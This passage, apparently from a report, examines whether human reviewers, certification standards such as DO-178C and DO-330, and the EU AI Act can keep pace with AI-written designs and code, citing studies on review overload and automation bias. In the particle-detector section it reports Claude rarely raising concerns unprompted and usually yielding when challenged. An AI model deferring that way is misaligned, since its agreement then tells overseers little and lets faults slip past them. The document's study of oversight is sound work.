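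The multiplication is valid only if the emergencies in the test resemble those that the program creates. If the program makes most of its mistakes in fog, and fog also blinds the monitor's sensor, a test with 30,000 emergencies in clear weather is nearly useless. Monitors can also do harm, for example when a false alarm on a motorway brings the car to a sudden halt in front of a lorry.

Some dangers are difficult to measure. A monitor that must recognise a pedestrian, or detect conditions the program was not designed for, will often use machine learning itself. The National Academies warn that such detectors also make errors. Their accuracy depends on whether the training data covered the relevant kinds of unfamiliar situation, which nobody can check before the system enters service. Run-time limits therefore work best where a simple instrument can measure the danger directly, as with distance,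 temperature or pressure.

Monitors also need a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop and a chemical plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its monitor must hand over to a second, simpler controller that can land it. A bracket has no such fallback, but the flight controls can block commands that would load it beyond what the engineers tested.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives another reason to want such a fallback. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% are far worse than their certificates claim, at one in 100. A passenger who cannot tell them apart faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong. If engineers can show by a separate argument that even the bad models do no worse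 than one in 10,000, the risk falls to about one in 100,000. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound. Strigini adds that long operation without surprises should also raise confidence, though the fallback matters most in the early years, before that experience exists.

### Statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify neural networks without looking inside them. A public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and which conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then run a statistical test and receive the certificate if the test's upper bound on the failure rate was low enough. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians, with the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours.

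The test starts with pictures in which the network correctly recognised a pedestrian. Software makes many copies of each picture, slightly altered with glare, scratches or noise, and records how strongly the network favours its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical adjustment, the software uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. It averages these estimates over all the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

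This resembles the calculation for the bracket that breaks at 20 kilonewtons, and it avoids waiting for rare failures. But known physics supports the extrapolation for metal and not for a neural network. At one in a billion, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve six standard deviations from its centre, where there is almost no data. In one language-model comparison that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is impressively close, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the failure rate in their braking example.

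The sampling margin is a problem too. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, and say that developers can work out the required sample in advance. They do not give the number. For 99% confidence it is

pictures needed = 4.6 ÷ (2 × margin²)

With a margin of one in a billion, this comes to about 2 billion billion pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take some 73,000 years. Counting mistakes would take far fewer pictures, since 4.6 billion without a mistake would give the same confidence. But the one-in-a-billion margin is per picture, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the same target per hour would be stricter still.

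The test uses only pictures of pedestrians that the network had already recognised, so it leaves out the important danger that the network could miss a person completely. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate is void outside the chosen conditions. They call the braking example a proof of concept, and it contains no measured failure rate.

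Their proposal is more useful for modest targets. Requiring an authority to publish the acceptable failure rate before testing is better than approving a system because its paperwork is complete. Anyone with access to the system could also repeat the test. To show at 99% confidence that a network misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, a tester needs about 46,000 independent, realistic encounters without a miss. A company could collect that many, and a miss rate of one in 10,000 might be good enough if a separate monitor backs up the network.

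## Whether human reviewers can keep up and still find the faults

Run-time limits and outside tests reduce how much an engineer has to check, but someone still has to judge whether the limits are set correctly and the tests resemble real use. Reviewers do not get more time for this when a design system gets faster. Nearly all measurements of how review holds up under those conditions come from software, so they apply to brackets and aircraft only by analogy.

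### How much more there is to read

Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase rose from the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The amount of code merged per engineer has grown eightfold since 2024, but Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that this rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March, the company polled 130 employees on its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is also too high.

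A reviewer who reads every change has to read the lines that add little as well as the useful ones. Anthropic says that human review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay by a programmer, says this seldom happened before because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without planning.

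InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, faster than any human reviewer could work. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team now relies on automated checks and AI reviewers and asks for human approval depending on the risk.

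### The arithmetic of review capacity

The time an engineer needs to understand a single design limits the gain from a faster design system, and review limits the gain for a whole project in the same way:

project speed-up = 1 ÷ (review share + design share ÷ design speed-up)

If review takes a fifth of a project's time and design takes the rest, making only design eight times faster makes the whole project about 3.3 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1)). Even instant design would make it only five times faster, an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The limit can be much lower in practice. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development. At 30%, doing that work instantly would make the whole process at most about 1.4 times faster (1 ÷ 0.7), unless AI also sped up the meetings, debugging and other work.

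The review queue grows when agents produce changes faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose agents produce 40 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to review, for a total of 20 hours. Three reviewers with five hours each have 15 hours a day, enough for 30 changes. The queue therefore grows by 10 changes a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days.

The company can then let the queue grow, slow the agents to 30 changes a day, cut each review to 22.5 minutes, or let ten changes a day through unreviewed. If the changes also become 50% longer, each review takes 45 minutes, and 40 changes take 30 hours, twice the 15 hours the reviewers have. Keeping up with stress reports for aircraft parts would be harder still. If each report took five hours to check, three engineers could check only three a day.

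Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as

number of items × review time per item ≤ reviewers' total time

and works out how long extra capacity lasts if the left side keeps growing by a fixed percentage. At 30% a year, doubling the capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Anthropic's merged code grew eightfold in about two years, which is an average of one doubling every eight months, so at that rate twice as many reviewers would gain the company only eight months.

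Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone may submit work and the reviewing body can't control how much arrives. An engineering company runs the agents itself, so it can control how much work they send to reviewers. If its reviewers are overloaded, the company has chosen, perhaps without realizing it, not to slow the agents down.

### What gave way

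*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of changes they merged. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then the volume of changes was 3.1 times that of early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

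| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The percentages understate the shift because the totals grew too. For every 100 changes the firm had before, it now has 310. Of these, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but each person's capacity for detailed review seems to have barely changed, and most of the extra changes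 were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all.

Other sources show the same strain. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) compares teams' periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers. With high use, median review time was five times as long, the average change was 51% larger, and 31% more changes were merged without review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated changes on the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. They warn against treating counts of reviews as a measure of human oversight.

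Whether a person reviews a change may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research, where the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-assisted changes than of the others, by a median of about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor suitable weight. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the share of changes with a human review fell below 30%.

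Code reviewers report being overstretched. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the survey respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. While 47% said they now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, 19% said they did so less often. Nearly half said code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush wanted an approval, not a review.

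Developers in the survey also reported improvements. 47% said that descriptions of changes now lacked context less often, while 20% said more often, and 71% said their reviews now dealt more with design and intent. These are opinions, and only 9% of those invited took part. Developers who used AI to review did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the first to try it.

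### Whether more faults get through

The two largest sets of records show different results for defects. In the Faros data, bugs per developer rose by 54% with high AI use. Part of that increase is due to more code, since bugs per change rose by 28%. However, incidents per change more than tripled. At the firm with the doubling target, reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers there were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

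Neither result is conclusive. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its comparison cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes at those companies over the two years. He and colleagues had no stake in the answer, but they studied a single firm, and they say that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

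Counts of faults can also look better as review gets worse. A company sees the faults that its reviewers catch:

faults caught = changes × share faulty × share caught

faults missed = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)

Suppose 5% of a company's changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those. Among 100 changes, they catch four faults and miss one. If the company then produces 300 changes and hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the faulty ones, they catch six and miss nine. Managers would see faults caught per change fall by half and might well think the code had improved. The missed faults show up later, if someone traces an incident or accident back to them.

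Patent offices provide some evidence that hurried review is worse. Naito cites a study of examiners who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Examiners judge whether an invention is new, not whether it is safe, but like design reviewers, they are qualified people with a fixed time to find what is wrong with a technical document.

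### Why people accept wrong answers

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because automation bias can affect unhurried reviewers too. They may stop looking for problems that a reliable machine has missed, or follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Even a diligent reviewer who has checked 200 outputs and found nothing wrong has some reason to expect the next one to be fine, and has other work to do.

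Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the first effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid failed to point one out, students who had it responded 59% of the time. Students without an aid, who had to watch the gauges themselves, responded to the same events 97% of the time.

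Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, though even the most experienced would have done far better by ignoring it.

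Reviewers may miss a larger share of faults as design systems improve, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If design reviewers behaved in the same way, they would miss 35 faulty designs in a batch of 1,000 that contained 500, and three in a batch of 1,000 that contained ten. The rarer faults would therefore do less harm in total, although each would be more likely to get past the reviewer.

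*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies that used current kinds of AI agent. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company. The agents browsed the web to answer questions or complete tasks, and recorded their steps, with explanations and screenshots, for people to check.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's own website and said "I'm just gonna trust it".

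The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements with the assumptions the agent had made.

| Format | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
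| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it showed a sensible plan and hid the mistakes made in carrying it out. The swapped sign on the tailplane bracket is this kind of mistake, since every step of the stress analysis would look normal. But the comparison between formats is rough, because each format came with different questions.

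The third study was better controlled. Each participant used both the ordinary interface and one the team built to combine the checklist with links to the full record. People who found an error took an average of 3.8 minutes with the new interface and 4.5 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from two fewer rejections of right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the ordinary one.

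With so few participants, the true rise in confidence could easily be much smaller than it looks. They were answering questions about web pages, and none of these experiments had engineers reviewing a design. But the result suggests that companies risk adopting an interface that makes review faster and more pleasant but could leave just as many faults in place, while everyone involved feels surer that there are none.

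Reviewers are sometimes suspicious of AI work rather than too trusting of it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. Naito also cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it carried an AI label. But a reviewer who is suspicious of AI in general still has to know where to look to find the fault.

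### A particle detector designed in conversation

Charles Young, a physicist at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, tested this on a physical design. In April 2026 he asked Claude to propose a detector for the Future Circular Collider, a particle accelerator planned for a 91-kilometre tunnel near Geneva, and then questioned it about each part. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) reports how the design changed.

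In Claude's first proposal, the detector measured the energy of electrons and photons with a liquefied noble gas, which has to sit inside a cold vessel. Young asked how thick the vessel was. Its walls turned out to spoil the measurement before the particles reached the liquid, removing the technology's main advantage, so Claude switched to crystals. Another question led Claude to move the detector's magnet to a place where it would cost about a quarter as much. For the outermost layer, Claude had picked an advanced technology that was far better than the job required, which it replaced with plain plastic bars. By the end, six major features had changed.

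Young also caught plain errors. One estimate was wrong by a factor of two. Another error was that an instrument was supposed to monitor its own accuracy using the same events it measured, so a fault in the instrument could have gone undetected. A test rig that takes its load directions from the faulty bracket model has the same flaw.

This is encouraging evidence for human review, because an expert greatly improved a machine's design by asking good questions, without having to produce the first draft. But later, while editing the written account with Claude's help, Young found inconsistent numbers, unsupported quantitative claims and arguments that failed on closer inspection. Young, an experienced physicist, had missed these during a long conversation spent looking for weaknesses. They may have been easier to find on the second reading because a document puts the numbers side by side, while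 a conversation deals with one part at a time.

Claude contributed little to the search for faults, and Young compares it to an "unusually well-read but inexperienced newcomer". It rarely raised a concern about anything Young had not challenged, so it tended to miss the same faults Young missed. It also usually gave way when challenged, so its agreement was weak evidence that Young was right. In one case it left out a well-known effect that makes argon a good gas for tracking particles, then explained the effect correctly as soon as Young mentioned it.

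The exercise involved one physicist and one model without web access, and newer systems may criticise their own work more. Nobody has simulated or built the detector, so there is no way to know how many faults remain, and Young doesn't count those found in editing. Claude also helped write the chapter that assesses its performance. The exercise suggests that one careful review by one expert, even if it finds many faults, is not enough for a design that people are about to build.

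### Whether engineers lose the ability to check

Young's best questions came from years of building, running and repairing detectors, and much of what such work teaches never appears in print. Engineers usually start learning it through routine tasks. A junior stress analyst works out the loads on dozens of brackets, gets some wrong, is corrected by a senior colleague and gradually learns what a plausible answer looks like. Agents are taking over these tasks, so a company with excellent reviewers today could have nobody to replace them in fifteen years.

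In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers agreed that their review conversations felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. One engineer felt reduced to "a pass through back to these LLMs" because the code's author handed every review comment to an agent. But opinion was almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), so the developers were not negative about every aspect of review.

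In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks with an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI did not make people significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The experiment shows that people can finish a task without learning from it, but it covered a single short session, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

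Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, suggests that junior developers may increasingly become the first to check AI output, while senior engineers concentrate on architecture. The prediction is based on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar accounts by practitioners. If it is right, companies would be giving the first check to the people least able to do it. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often.

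Skills that people have already learned may last longer than this suggests. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Design review consists almost entirely of tasks like those. The pilots had also once learned to fly by hand, whereas the next generation of engineers may never learn to do stress calculations by hand.

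Some evidence from software goes against the gloomier predictions. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, programmers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to develop further. Engineers have also given up skills before without obvious harm. Few of them now solve large systems of equations by hand, for example. It makes sense to let a skill go when the tool that replaces it is reliable and some other check would reveal the tool's mistakes.

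The Sleipner platform is a warning about the second condition. A rough hand calculation would have exposed the computer's error. After the platform sank in 1991, engineers were able to design most of its replacement with 1970s methods because enough of them still knew how to use them.

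## Whether certification and law keep a person responsible

A software company that runs short of reviewers can release code nobody has read, but an aircraft maker can't lawfully do the same with flight controls, because a regulator has to approve the design first and expects evidence of how the company checked it. Most of the relevant rules predate AI design systems, but they rarely let a company use a tool's output unchecked. They are much vaguer about how well the person checking the output has to understand it.

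### Tracing each line of code to a requirement

Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, a similar European body, publishes the equivalent standard, ED-12C. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on aircraft software, EASA accepts the standard as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, and the FAA has an almost identical document. A company may propose another method if it is equally safe. Either way, the company applying for approval has to produce the evidence.

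The standard grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. At the higher levels, developers must be able to trace every part of the program to a reason it exists.

Suppose a program must never move an aircraft's elevator by more than 10 degrees at speeds above 250 knots. Engineers number this requirement, break it into more detailed ones, and record which lines of code implement each one and which tests check it. A reviewer can then trace requirements to code to find missing functions, and trace code back to requirements to find functions nobody asked for.

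Unrequested code is a particular problem with language models. In the AUMOVIO study, models added a check for empty addresses to almost every function. Under DO-178C, engineers also measure which parts of the program the tests have run, and a check for something that never happens may not be run. For each such check, someone then has to write a requirement and a test, justify leaving it in, or delete it.

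Developers must also define and follow a coding standard, so *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) ran C++ code from several chatbots through an automatic checker. But passing such a check meets only one of the standard's many objectives.

Traceability does not show that the requirements are right. The consultant Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that validating them is outside DO-178C and is the job of the engineers responsible for the whole system. If a requirement has up and down swapped, the code, the tests and the links between them can still all be consistent with it.

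### When a tool's output may go unchecked

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal guide from a user group, explains that a company has to qualify a tool that replaces or automates a step DO-178C requires, unless the company verifies the output independently of the tool. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, because they test the finished software.

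The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool does and on the level of the aircraft software.

| What the tool does, with nobody verifying its output | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Performs one check and is the reason for dropping others | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Performs one check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

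TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. A design system that wrote Level A flight-control code would need TQL-1 if nobody compared the code with the requirements. An AI reviewer that only checked whether the code followed the coding standard would need TQL-5, which doesn't require the company to show how the tool was developed.

This way of qualifying an AI reviewer is more restrictive than it looks. The company must still specify what the reviewer has to detect and show that it does so in the setting where engineers will use it. The company then gets credit only for that one check. If it also wants to drop other checks, it must qualify the reviewer to TQL-4 for Level A and B software. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several "verification filters" to catch errors, and using the reviewer to justify dropping another check removes one of them. The table does not account for whether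 the remaining filters miss the same faults, which is a serious omission if several of them are language models.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Olivier Charrier, an engineer at the software company Wind River, raised the problem at a workshop on safety-critical software in June 2026. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) points out that AI results are probabilistic, while qualification assumes that a tool is predictable. He also asks how developers trained the model, and whether anyone can estimate its false alarms and missed faults or explain its decisions. He concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes.

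Randomness is probably the least of these difficulties, since a company can freeze a model and fix its random choices so that the same prompt always gives the same code. Specifying what the tool should do is harder. At the stricter levels, the tool's requirements have to describe all its functions, and its developers have to verify it against them. Developers of a conventional generator that turns diagrams into code can list every kind of block and the code it should produce. Nobody can write such a list for a model that accepts any English sentence and may produce different code if an engineer rewords it slightly. A change to a qualified tool also requires an analysis of its effects and new verification, so a model that its vendor replaces every few months would need requalifying about as often.

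The practical alternative is to verify a model's output as if a person had written it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a company relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. If the company used a second language model to do the checking, it would have to qualify that model instead, because nobody would be verifying the second model's output.

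Formal proof might help certify AI-written code that people have barely reviewed. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026), which introduced FORGE, argues that code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification under DO-178C, and uses proof tools to supply some of the missing evidence. An appendix to DO-330 discusses how a qualified tool might verify the output of an unqualified one. A company could therefore qualify the proof checker instead of the much larger language model, though only for the properties that the proofs cover.

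If human review becomes nominal, a company breaks the rule by relying on an unqualified tool with no verification, but its records look the same as those of a company whose engineers read everything. DO-178C sets no limit on how much one reviewer may approve in a day. EASA's paper acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic, which is a good question but doesn't yet come with a way to measure the answer.

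Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, sort uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how easily people can observe the resulting artefact. This classification may be more useful than asking only whether somebody checks the output. An engineer can read a single generated test in a minute, but would find it far harder to inspect 200 files that a model edited overnight.

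### The car industry's version

Carmakers use ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018). According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D (the most demanding), which sets how rigorous and independent the checking must be. Sudden loss of braking on a motorway, for example, would do badly on all three ratings.

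Under ISO 26262, engineers consider whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce or hide a fault, and how likely they would be to notice. If they are highly confident that they would prevent or catch such errors, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they need evidence such as tests of the tool or an assessment of its development process.

This is close to the aviation rule but puts more weight on how well the checking works. A carmaker that claims high confidence because its engineers review all AI-written code ought to know what share of faults those engineers catch, including when they are overloaded.

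The outside check also varies more for cars than for airliners. European authorities approve a type of car before it goes on sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards. American law does not require them to follow ISO 26262, an industry standard.

### Rules for AI on board and rules for AI in the design office

Most of the new rules in preparation concern AI that works inside the finished product, such as a camera system that recognises a runway. They would not apply to an aircraft that contains no AI, even though AI could have written every line of its software.

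The main aviation standard in preparation, ED-324/ARP6983, covers aircraft systems and equipment "implemented with machine learning". In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), whose joint committee is writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting guidance is due in mid-2027. Even if the standard is published on time, a company whose agents write ordinary flight-control code will still work under DO-178C and DO-330.

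EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on "advanced automation", in which the person responsible for an operation may be far away or absent.

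*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "trustworthy AI tools" for 2024 to 2027 as a separate item alongside the main rulemaking. So far the agency has said that a company should verify a tool's output or qualify the tool, but it has not explained how to qualify a language model.

A draft international standard may cover AI design systems sooner. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from the same workshop as Charrier's, the draft ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI systems has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It is probably the closest thing to a rule written for design systems, but aviation regulators would still have to decide whether to accept it.

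Regulators may also use AI themselves. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in November 2026 that the agency was exploring AI for certifying new kinds of aircraft, such as electric ones that take off vertically. Exploring AI is still far from letting it decide that an aircraft complies. Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was a finalist in an EASA competition in September. Such tools could relieve some overworked officials. But if a company uses one model to draft its compliance documents and the regulator uses a similar one to read them, both models could easily miss the same mistake.

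### What the reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know

The 737 MAX accidents are a good test of delegated review, because people with the power to reject a design approved it without knowing how it had changed. The accidents involved no AI; engineers specified the software at the centre of them, and programmers wrote it.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The software, MCAS, tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

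American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to make compliance findings on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and about 45 people in an FAA office oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

MCAS originally worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Some FAA engineers were still working from the earlier description. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

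The FAA group that decides on pilot training did not know about the low-speed version of MCAS when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

Boeing also mistakenly assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation and correct it within seconds, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating determined how rigorously engineers had to analyse failures, including failure of the single sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that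 anyone had told the agency.

Everyone downstream of the specification could have done careful, competent work and still approved the aircraft, because the software did what the specification required. Following DO-178C would not have exposed the problem either, since the standard takes the requirements as given. An AI design system that revises a design every day would make it easier for reviewers to approve something other than what they had studied. But AI could also help. A program such as Beyond Aero's Sentinel, which compares each change with the company's records, should detect that a safety document gives a limit of 0.6 degrees while the design gives 2.5.

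Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and companies may not pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA also may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behavior. This last rule is the most useful precedent for AI-made designs, because the regulator checks the assumptions itself even when it lets others check the calculations.

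### Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act reaches a design tool

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An AI design system that met these requirements would be much easier to supervise.

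But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act defines a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The software that sized the tailplane bracket is not a component of the aircraft, even though a bad bracket could be dangerous.

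The other way is to appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The list does not include engineering design, but it does include safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

On a plain reading, Article 14 does not apply to an ordinary design tool. It may apply to a system that keeps adjusting a power grid's safety controls after they enter service, because that system is arguably part of the grid's operation. If a design system produces an AI pedestrian detector for a machine, the detector may be high-risk even though the design system is not. In that case, Article 25 requires the supplier of tools used in the detector to agree in writing with the detector's provider on the information and help the provider needs.

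Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, even for AI on board. Article 108 instead requires aviation rule-makers to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, into account when they write rules on AI safety components. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements.

The Act's duties were originally set to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Today, the duty of human review for a company that uses AI to design aircraft parts comes from aviation law.

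### Who pays when nobody looked

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School commentary on StrongDM's unreviewed software, argues that existing law assumes someone looked at the work. If a security product fails because of an error no person saw, it is unclear whether responsibility lies with the engineers who set up the process, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product.

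According to the commentary, there is also a gap in disclosure. A seller could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the code, other agents tested it, and the code's satisfaction score passed the threshold. The customer could not judge this, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score. The contract probably contains the same "as is" disclaimer that software companies used when people wrote and reviewed every line. A confident seller might instead offer a warranty tied to its test scores, but insurers have no category for such a product.

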